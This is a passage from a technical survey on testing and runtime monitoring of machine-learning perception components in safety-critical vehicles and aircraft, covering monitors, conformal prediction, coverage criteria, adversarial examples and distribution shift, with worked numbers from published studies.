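Suppose a detector fails on 1 image in 1,000 and the monitor misses a tenth of those failures. Out of 10,000 images, the detector gets ten wrong and the monitor rejects nine of them, so the rate of unhandled failures falls to 1 in 10,000. But if the monitor also rejects 1% of the 9,990 images that the detector gets right, it raises about 100 false alarms, and only 9 of its about 109 rejections are justified. At ten images a second, a false alarm would occur about every ten seconds.

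Testers also need evidence of the monitor's miss rate, which they can measure only on images that the detector gets wrong. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses less than a tenth of failures, they have to see it catch 29 failures out of 29. Finding 29 failures takes about 29,000 random images, almost as many as the 30,000 that the zero-failure bound requires for a claim of 1 in 10,000. The monitor can make the system safer, but it does not greatly reduce the number of images needed to demonstrate that safety.

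### Checking the operating conditions

The most direct check compares the current conditions with the ODD, usually using other sensors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within similar limits for sideways position and attitude. A rule like this is conventional software, so engineers can test it with equivalence classes and boundary values. But such a rule checks only what the sensors measure, and this one had no information about the weather.

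Someone also has to choose the conditions and their limits. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from a hazard of a self-parking car, such as failing to detect an object, and use a fault tree to find the conditions that contribute to it. They then give each condition measurable ranges. Fog, for instance, has five levels, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. During operation, a Bayesian network combines the measured conditions to estimate the detector's current reliability.

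They refine the limits with decision trees, which learn thresholds from simulated drives. Their published example shows why someone should check the result. One rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, but another with the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is not too much rain.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues used a simple version that measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.

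Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder should reconstruct inputs unlike the training data badly, which lets a monitor reject them, but it can reconstruct some of them perfectly. Suppose the upper and lower halves of every training image are equally bright, with a value between 0.3 and 0.7. An autoencoder could store only the average of the two values and use it for both halves. It would reproduce an image with values of 0.6 and 0.6 exactly. It would also turn an image with values of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.6 and 0.6, a mean squared error of 0.09, so the monitor could reject that image. But it would reproduce a completely white image, with both values at 1, without any error, although no training image was nearly so bright.

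Monitors can also examine the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues recorded these values for correct detections in the training data, sorted them into groups, and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes single unfamiliar inputs from gradual changes in the data as a whole. A single unfamiliar input can trigger a fallback or an alert, while a gradual change may require developers to retrain the component and the out-of-distribution detector and revise the safety case. Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error, because a network may answer correctly on an unfamiliar image and fail on an ordinary one.

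### Estimating uncertainty

Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network is about its answer. The simplest monitor rejects answers that the network assigns a low probability, but a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Developers can also train several networks and reject an input when their answers differ. This fails if all the networks learned the same mistake from the same images.

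Conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a train's network classifies signals as red or green, and engineers will tolerate a share α of lists without the right answer. They take n labelled images that they did not use in training and give each the score

s = 1 − (probability that the network assigned to the right answer).

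They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take as their threshold q the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the list contains every answer whose score would be at most q. The guarantee is

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 images and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. If that score is 0.7, the list includes each colour to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If the network assigns 95% to red and 5% to green, the list contains only red. If it assigns 60% to red and 40% to green, the list contains both colours, and the train should treat the signal as red.

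The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. The guarantee holds for any network, although a poor one produces longer lists. It does not apply if the engineers collected the 999 images in summer and the new one shows snow.

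Like the zero-failure bound, the guarantee holds only on average, so the lists could omit the right colour far more often at night than by day. Strict targets also require many images: at least 999,999 for α = 1 in a million. With fewer, the required position is beyond the last score, so every list has to include every answer.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

Engineers can also let a learned component control the vehicle until it comes close to danger, when a simpler, verified controller takes over. This is often called a simplex architecture.

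Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a delivery vehicle, and a radar measures the distance to a stationary obstacle. The vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 6 m/s². The switch takes 0.3 seconds, during which the learned controller might still accelerate at 3 m/s². The vehicle would cover 4.3 metres in that time and reach 14.79 metres per second. It would then need

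14.79² / (2 × 6) ≈ 18.2 metres

to stop. If the trusted controller takes over at a distance of 22.5 metres plus a safety margin, the vehicle stops in time whatever the learned controller does. Nobody has to test the learned controller on every input to rule out this collision, although the argument still depends on the radar, the brakes and the grip of the road.

Perception is harder to protect this way. A trusted controller can avoid a pedestrian only if it receives the pedestrian's position, which the learned detector is supposed to provide. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks.

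### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. They counted the detector's answer as correct only if the predicted box closely overlapped the true one, and by this standard it was wrong on 20.2% of images. The table gives the results as shares of the images the detector got wrong and of those it got right.

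| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Four image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together reduced wrong but accepted answers from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. They rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have reduced the figure to 12%. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance. The check of operating conditions has another purpose, since an aircraft outside its ODD should not rely on the detector even if its answer is right. Dario and colleagues used simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and they consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

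### A pedestrian emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and chose a very narrow ODD: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a learned detector examines the camera image. If it reports a pedestrian, the image goes to a "safety cage", an autoencoder and a few hand-written rules, such as one that pedestrians do not fly. SMIRK brakes only if the cage accepts the detection. Otherwise it leaves the driver in control.

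If the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, though the driver can still brake. Braking for a harmless object, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The cage is meant to prevent ghost braking. Independent testers evaluated the system on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
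| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The cage cut them by a factor of 14, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but for the requirement on sequences this depends on which limit applies. As written, that requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and SMIRK with the cage exceeds that.

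The test images show a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appears in the training data. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 pedestrians missed because of the cage, although the detector had recognised him almost every time. This suggests that the autoencoder does not distinguish a person in unfamiliar clothes from an unfamiliar object, since both differ from the training data. If a third of the images within 50 metres show the construction worker, SMIRK misses him in about 8% of those, which is over the 7% limit, even though the average across all pedestrians is within it.

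SMIRK continues to ignore an object once the cage has rejected it, so one wrong rejection can cancel the braking altogether. The developers switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

They then ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape such as a cube or cone. It braked for every pedestrian at the first opportunity, avoided 23 of the 25 collisions, and never braked for a shape. In the two scenarios that ended in a collision, the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres away. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, braking in all of them would support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of cases.

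### Estimates for each situation

SMIRK's cage evaluates single images. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) instead estimates a component's performance separately for each combination of conditions in the ODD, such as rain at night. It uses subjective logic to calculate a belief and an uncertainty for each combination. Engineers could use these estimates to decide in which conditions to allow the component to operate.

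Herd and colleagues applied it to a network that detects people and vehicles in 10,000 street images. "Expected rate" in the table is their estimate of the share of people the network finds.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
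| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog does not show in the overall rate. With only 22 people in fog, the true rate there could plausibly be from 8% to 45%, but even 45% is far below the average. Herd and colleagues say that such a result would justify keeping the vehicle out of those conditions or collecting more data there.

The vehicle's identification of its situation may be uncertain. If the probability of rain is 80%, CUBICS adds 0.8 of an observed failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. Confident misidentifications distort the estimates more. If 1% of the observations from clear days were labelled "fog at dawn or dusk", the expected rate for fog would double to about 51%. The uncertainty would fall to 0.03, so the wrong figure would also look more reliable.

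Realistic ODDs have dozens of conditions, and most combinations of them would contain few or no observations. The estimates also do not cover situations that nobody has defined. Herd and colleagues leave the connection to runtime monitors for future work.

### When the monitor is also learned

SMIRK's autoencoder learned what is normal from a finite set of images, and the testers checked it with only a few kinds of unfamiliar object. It rejected every cube and pyramid, but that gives little reason to expect it to reject a deer or a plastic bag. The question of whether tests are sufficient evidence therefore applies to the monitor as well, and would also apply to a second learned monitor added to check the first.

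Dario and colleagues' second experiment shows how uneven the results can be. They set their monitors using ordinary training images, then tested them on images with added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances. The table shows the share of the detector's errors that two of the monitors caught.

| Disturbance | Caught by image properties | Caught by internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 37% | 21% |
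| Heavy fog | 96% | 27% |
| Medium blur, as through frosted glass | 15% | 16% |
| Slight noise | 100% | 12% |
| Strong noise | 100% | 6% |

The first monitor missed 85% of the errors under medium frosted-glass blur, but a tester who had tried only noise would have considered it perfect. With slight noise, it also rejected nearly every image, even though the detector would have got 68% of the images right. The monitor of internal values had been the best of the three on ordinary images, but it caught hardly any of the detector's errors under strong noise, which made the detector wrong on 82% of images.

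Sahu and Carlan found a similar contrast with their stop-sign network. A monitor of its neurons reduced the share of missed signs in artificial snow from 32.6% to 7.9% among the images it accepted. For images with calculated disturbances, the rate of false detections fell only from 25.8% to about 22.5%. They say it is challenging to design monitors for scenarios missing from the data.

Engineers can respond to this objection by using simpler monitors, such as the ODD check, which they can inspect and verify. But a verified monitor may still be poor at detecting errors. The ODD check on the runway detector rejected almost the same share of the images the detector got right as of those it got wrong.

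Physical plausibility checks rely on facts that hold for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the aircraft's position is known from another source, a program can calculate where the runway should appear and reject a box far from it. A program can also reject a pedestrian detection that jumps ten metres between two images. Such checks work less well for missed objects, because an empty road is plausible. They can flag a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes, but not one the detector never found.

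Narrowing the domain reduces the variety that the component and the monitor have to handle. SMIRK's developers narrowed the domain a great deal, but their system still had trouble with a construction worker who was within its ODD. A narrow domain also makes the system less useful and requires a way to recognise when the vehicle leaves it.

### When there is no safe fallback

All these methods assume that the vehicle can do something safe when the monitor rejects an input. In the example with 10,000 images, the monitor replaces ten unhandled failures with one failure and 109 fallbacks. This is an improvement only if a fallback is, on average, less than about a twelfth as dangerous as a failure. A car parking at walking pace can easily meet that condition by stopping. On a motorway, an emergency stop can cause the kind of accident that the monitor is supposed to prevent.

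Handing control to a person takes time. SMIRK can leave a rejected case to the driver because the driver is already driving, but a passenger who is reading may need more than the four seconds before a collision to take over. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second is about 80 seconds from the runway at the far end of the runway detector's ODD and about two seconds away at the near end. A pilot alerted at the far end can switch to other instruments or abandon the approach, but a pilot alerted at the near end hardly has time to react.

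The fallback can also fail for the same reason that triggered it. Fog that makes a monitor reject the camera images may also keep the pilot from seeing the runway, so the aircraft would need radio guidance or enough fuel to land elsewhere.

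## Does a passed test say anything about similar inputs?

A monitor that accepts only images resembling the training data is useful only if the component handles such images well. Equivalence classes and coverage criteria similarly assume that a component that gets one input right will probably get similar inputs right. Random sampling does not need this assumption, because the zero-failure bound holds wherever the failures lie. If the assumption is true, a few well-chosen tests could replace thousands of random ones.

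### What each side predicts

Suppose a detector fails on a share p of all images. A tester divides the images into classes, draws one image at random, and then draws a second from the same class. If ρ is the correlation between the two results, the second image fails with probability

p(1 − ρ) if the first one passed,
p + ρ(1 − p) if the first one failed.

ρ is 1 under the uniformity hypothesis and 0 if similarity has no bearing on the results. Burton and colleagues' argument suggests that ρ could be low even for near-copies of one photograph, while testers who rely on coverage expect it to be high if they choose the classes well. The table uses a failure rate of 1.3%.

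| Classes | ρ | Second image fails after a pass | Second image fails after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the results | 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A tenth of images in hard classes | 0.066 | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Perfectly uniform | 1 | 0% | 100% |

In the middle row, the detector fails on 10% of images in the hard classes and on 0.33% of the others. Although these rates differ by a factor of 30, one pass hardly changes the expected failure rate for the next image in the same class. After 30 passes, that rate falls to about 0.4%. One failure makes another six times as likely, so similarity can help testers find more failures near a known one.

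Li and colleagues explain code coverage in much the same terms. It works, they argue, because inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, and because covering every part forces testers to try unusual inputs. Let H be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let Z be the input's class. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z]).

The first term is the variation within classes, the second is the variation between them, and ρ is the second term divided by the total. Their method of sampling by the last hidden layer roughly halved the number of labels needed. If it worked exactly like sampling from fixed classes, ρ would be about 0.5. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a network's representation can contain useful information about where the network fails. Finer classes can raise ρ, but a small sample then covers a smaller share of them.

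### Changes too small to see

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network change a correct answer to a wrong one. A common way to find them is projected gradient descent. A program repeatedly calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the network's error and makes that change, while keeping the total change within a limit.

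These examples refute the uniformity hypothesis for any class that contains every image within a small distance of a photograph, unless someone has proved local robustness there. They do not show that most images in the class fail, because the program searches for a failure and does not count the successes around it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues connected the two kinds of failure by comparing the share of randomly disturbed images that a network gets wrong with the distance from the original image to the nearest error.

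The connection is exact for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The images on the threshold form a flat boundary at some distance d from the original image. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and this part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate under noise is therefore

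μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

As an example, a colour image has 32 × 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the noise has σ = 0.1. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. The last column of the table shows how many of the 256 brightness levels each value would change by if the distance to the nearest error were spread evenly over all 3,072 values. The noise changes a value by about 25 levels.

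| Share of noisy copies wrong | Distance to the nearest error | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.6 levels |
| 1% | 0.23 | 1.1 levels |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.4 levels |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 2.2 levels |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 2.8 levels |

Even a classifier that gets only one noisy copy in a billion wrong would have an error less than three levels away. Cutting the failure rate ten-million-fold, from 1% to one in a billion, leaves the nearest error less than three times as far away as before.

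Networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples departed from the prediction most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

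One photograph of a panda shows both the strength and the limits of the formula. A network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of the photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts that the same error occurs at a distance of 0.246 from the original. A search for an image misclassified as a miniature poodle found one at 0.189, but a search for an image misclassified as anything found one at 0.024. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 0.024 is a small fraction of one brightness level, so an ordinary image file could not record it.

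The isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about Gaussian noise, holds for any classifier. If 1% of the noisy copies in the example are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. In its general form, the theorem also implies that at least 99% lie within 0.47 of an error, or about two brightness levels per value. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a similar bound for a simple artificial data set.

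A tester who picks a noisy copy at random will see a correct answer 99 times out of 100, but a tester who searches near almost any of those copies can find an input that gets a wrong answer. A passed test can therefore be good evidence about typical neighbours without being evidence about the worst one. The theorem covers only noisy copies, and does not give the chance that a car's camera will record an image that causes one of these errors.

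### Blur, fog and compression

Real photographs can be affected by blur, fog and compression. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies 15 such corruptions to photographs at five levels of severity. They compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with one trained on images with added noise. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the five levels.

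| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |

Training with noise helped against noise, blur and compression but made the network worse in fog and low contrast. Training on adversarial examples had a similar side effect on a network for small photographs. Under the most severe loss of contrast, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Good results under one disturbance therefore don't show that a component tolerates another, even if both look mild to a person.

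The researchers also found by chance that compressing images made the network trained with noise much less accurate, although the compression was not designed to cause errors. When the program added the strongest noise to photographs in memory, the network was 57% accurate. On the published versions of the same pictures, which were stored as compressed files, it was 10% accurate. People find the two versions hard to tell apart. In one case, the network identified a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression and called it a submarine afterwards.

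Those networks are old, but newer ones still have the problem. The 2026 verification competition included a network that classifies small photographs. For about a fifth of the images it classified correctly, the verification program either found that changing the brightness by at most two levels could cause an error, or could not rule this out. Dario and colleagues' runway detector, also from 2026, failed on most images with strong noise.

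### Reworded questions

For language models, the equivalent of a slightly altered image is a slightly altered sentence. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers that two questions have different meanings. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reverses it, even though a human reader would recognize both words.

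They produced such changes automatically by altering letters, replacing words or both. For each original sentence, they kept one change that flipped the answer and one that did not. Because they searched for both kinds, the example gives little evidence of how often ordinary rewording changes an answer. The models, which include BERT, T5 and Llama 2, are also far behind those in use in 2026.

Jones and colleagues' 2025 forecasts deal with something closer to ordinary variation in wording. A few requests usually accounted for most of the risk, so a safe answer to one wording was poor evidence about the most dangerous wording. However, the worst results from several hundred wordings could still be used to make a useful forecast.

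### Whether coverage reveals untested failures

If inputs that activate the same neurons tend to succeed or fail together, inputs that activate new ones should expose failures that earlier tests missed. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, and showed that it measures how thoroughly tests exercise a network much better than line coverage of the Python code does. Almost any image runs the same lines of code, but a full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This comparison doesn't establish whether the remaining neurons have anything to do with failures.

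Structural coverage criteria divide a neural network's behaviour into small regions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short preliminary study, found adversarial examples throughout these regions but very few natural images. It argues that the success at finding faults reported in earlier work probably came from the search for adversarial examples, not from the coverage.

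Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger experiment. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity, which raises coverage. They used eight networks, two for steering a car and six for classifying images, to generate 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the test sets, with 64 comparisons for each property.

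| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong answers | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage. It is weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of tests chosen in other ways, because the added coverage term competes with the search for errors, and a program pursuing both aims may do worse at each. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless.

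Two smaller findings support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven program. Higher coverage did not produce correspondingly better networks, and projected gradient descent found errors more effectively. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports new failures in unusual cases even after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

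In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) argue, without an experiment, that a coverage gap is less informative for a neural network than for conventional software. In conventional software, if all the tests derived from the requirements pass but some code has not run, then a requirement is missing, the code does something unnecessary, or the test set is incomplete. This reasoning needs complete requirements that engineers can break down to the level of individual pieces of code, and a close link between those pieces and the program's behaviour. Neural networks have neither, so engineers can't draw similar conclusions from a neuron that no test activates. Ashmore and Banks still recommend coverage for other purposes, such as comparing training data with verification data.

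High neuron coverage can even be a bad sign. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set may activate most neurons because it shares the training set's biases. If neither set contains wheelchair users, no neuron may have learned to respond to them, and their absence from the test set will not lower the coverage figure.

In most early experiments, researchers added adversarial examples to a test set and saw coverage rise, but adding any new input can raise coverage. To separate the effect of adversarial examples from the effect of adding inputs, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that a language model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that kept the right answer or 5,000 that changed it. They did this for 33 combinations of coverage criteria and models, using three types of model.

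Averaged over Ren and colleagues' published results, the harmless versions raised the coverage value by 0.046 and the harmful ones by 0.048, so nearly all the rise came from the inputs being new. They put the average difference at 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in another. The difference is statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, so it is probably not all chance, but a tester could not use it to recognise failures.

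### Coverage and diversity

In Ren and colleagues' study, coverage worked better as a measure of variety. It generally rose when they made the test inputs more varied (in 26 of the 33 combinations) and when they included more of the possible answers (in 30 of the 33). Variety is useful if it reaches failures that repetitive tests miss, but that needs evidence.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that researchers have sometimes taken this for granted. They examined Neural Coverage, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Yuan and colleagues proposed this criterion in 2023, and it had outperformed its rivals. Yuan and colleagues judged the criteria by whether more diverse test sets received higher scores. Kim and colleagues argue that diversity is not the same as coverage, so a ranking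 of test sets by diversity can't be the standard for judging coverage criteria.

They also show that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although both original tests remain in the set. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

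Some results favour coverage. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (2022) reports an experiment with 1,500 automatically generated sentences for testing language classifiers. The researchers discarded every sentence that did not increase coverage, which removed more than 60% of them. The failure rate was higher among the remaining sentences, by an average of 7.29% for one model and 13.78% for another. This filtering reduces the effort per failure found, but it does not find more failures. If a model had failed on 300 of the 1,500 sentences, it would fail on at most about 200 of the 600 that remained, even if the reported increases are in percentage points.

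*NPC* (2022) compares natural errors, which are unaltered test images that the network got wrong, with adversarial errors. The researchers added growing numbers of errors to a set of 1,000 images. Coverage under two older criteria rose with the number of natural errors but did not always rise with the number of adversarial ones. Much of the evidence against coverage concerns adversarial errors, so it may understate how well coverage responds to the failures that matter on a road. However, this experiment did not separate wrong answers from new inputs as carefully as Ren and colleagues did.

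Kim and colleagues mention another approach, input domain coverage, that does not use the tested network's neurons. A separate network describes each input by a few learned features, and testers measure how many combinations of these features their tests include. This coverage reportedly correlates strongly with fault detection. The approach resembles covering combinations of light, weather and road, except that a program finds the categories.

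Ren and colleagues found that using coverage to guide the search for new tests produced 4.56% more adversarial examples according to their abstract, or 3.35% more according to their introduction. They advise weighing this small gain against the computing time, which is considerable for large models.

### Tests that could never occur

A program that generates tests by altering images can produce pictures no camera would record. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined how often this happens. They ran three test generators on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. They then trained a generative model on the original images and used it to estimate how probable each generated image was. They rejected images whose estimated probability fell below a threshold, which they had set by comparing digits with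 unrelated pictures, such as clothing.

On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by this standard, but the share depended heavily on the method. For handwritten digits, over 90% of the tests made by covering part of the image were invalid, compared with less than 1% of those made by blacking out small patches. One generator, DeepConcolic, produced no valid tests.

Invalid tests distort both sides of the comparison between coverage and failures. A wrong answer on a meaningless pattern counts as a failure, although it has no bearing on safety. The same pattern can also activate neurons that realistic images do not. In one network, 100 valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. In 72% of Dola and colleagues' comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. Without DeepConcolic, which accounts for a third of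 the comparisons, the share falls below 60%, but a tester who rewards coverage may still be rewarding invalid tests.

Dola and colleagues then added realism to the generator's objectives. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for the house numbers, with coverage at least as high as before.

Their standard of validity has a weakness, since it measures resemblance to the training data. The model rejected only 0.3% of genuine digits, but those came from the same collection as its training images. If a pedestrian data set contains no snow, such a model might reject a real photograph of a snowy street as invalid, and testers would lose a test they need. Testers of a vehicle would have to judge validity by whether the scene could occur in the ODD, and a person or a physical model can judge that better.

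### What similarity would have to mean

Adversarial errors can be much rarer when only inputs that can occur are counted. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task in which they knew which images were possible. With nearly unlimited training data, the network's ordinary errors lay close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only changes that produced another possible image, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained were mostly difficult cases near the boundary.

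If errors lay near such a boundary, a passed test would be more informative, because testers could tell from the scene which images were risky. But the result depended on a complete description of the possible images and almost unlimited data, neither of which is available for real streets. It mainly suggests what better data might achieve.

Distance in pixels is therefore a poor definition of similarity. It groups a photograph with many images that no camera will record, and separates it from a photograph of the same street a second later. A more useful definition would treat two inputs as similar if they come from scenes encountered in operation that share certain properties, which the tester fixes before seeing any results. The tester can then check the choice of properties by measuring ρ, which is high if they are the right ones. Consecutive camera images, for example, probably have a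 high ρ, so a pass on one is strong evidence about the next but weak evidence about an image of another street.

Testers could measure ρ by drawing 10,000 random images from operation and pairing each with another image from the same class. They would label the first image of every pair, but the second only if the first fails. With a failure rate of 1.3%, about 130 first images would fail, so only about 130 partners would need labels. About two of those partners would also fail if the classes are irrelevant to failure, compared with about ten if ρ is 0.066. Testers could use this method to compare classes based on weather and clothing with classes based on active neurons or the last hidden layer. For a language model, each class could hold ordinary rewordings of one question, written by people who are not trying to make the model fail.

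To settle the dispute about coverage, researchers would need a second experiment. They would train a few hundred detectors and test each on the same number of valid images, varying the coverage from one test set to another. They would then check whether, among the detectors that pass, those tested with higher coverage fail less often on a large collection of other images from operation. The failure rate should fall as coverage rises if coverage helps predict behaviour on untested inputs, but if the sceptics are right, it should stay the same because the number of tests is fixed. The researchers would have to repeat this for several tasks and kinds of network. A developer who retrains a detector would also have to measure ρ again, because the new network may group images differently.

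## Do test results hold in operation?

A value of ρ or a failure rate measured on one collection of images holds on the road only if the road resembles the source of those images closely enough. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development or testing and the data the component meets in operation. Testers can't draw a random sample from a component's operation before it enters service, so some shift is almost certain. Researchers have measured its effect by rebuilding well-known test sets, by comparing thousands of models on old and new data, and by testing medical models at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

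### Rebuilt test sets

A very mild shift occurs when someone makes a second test set in the same way as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet (1,000 categories) and CIFAR-10 (ten categories). They took new pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran existing models on the resulting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

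| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse, although their ranking hardly changed. Even the smallest drop in the table matters for safety, because the best CIFAR-10 network's failure rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

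Recht and colleagues divided the change into three parts. If S and S′ are the old and new test sets, D and D′ the distributions they come from, and L the error rate, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

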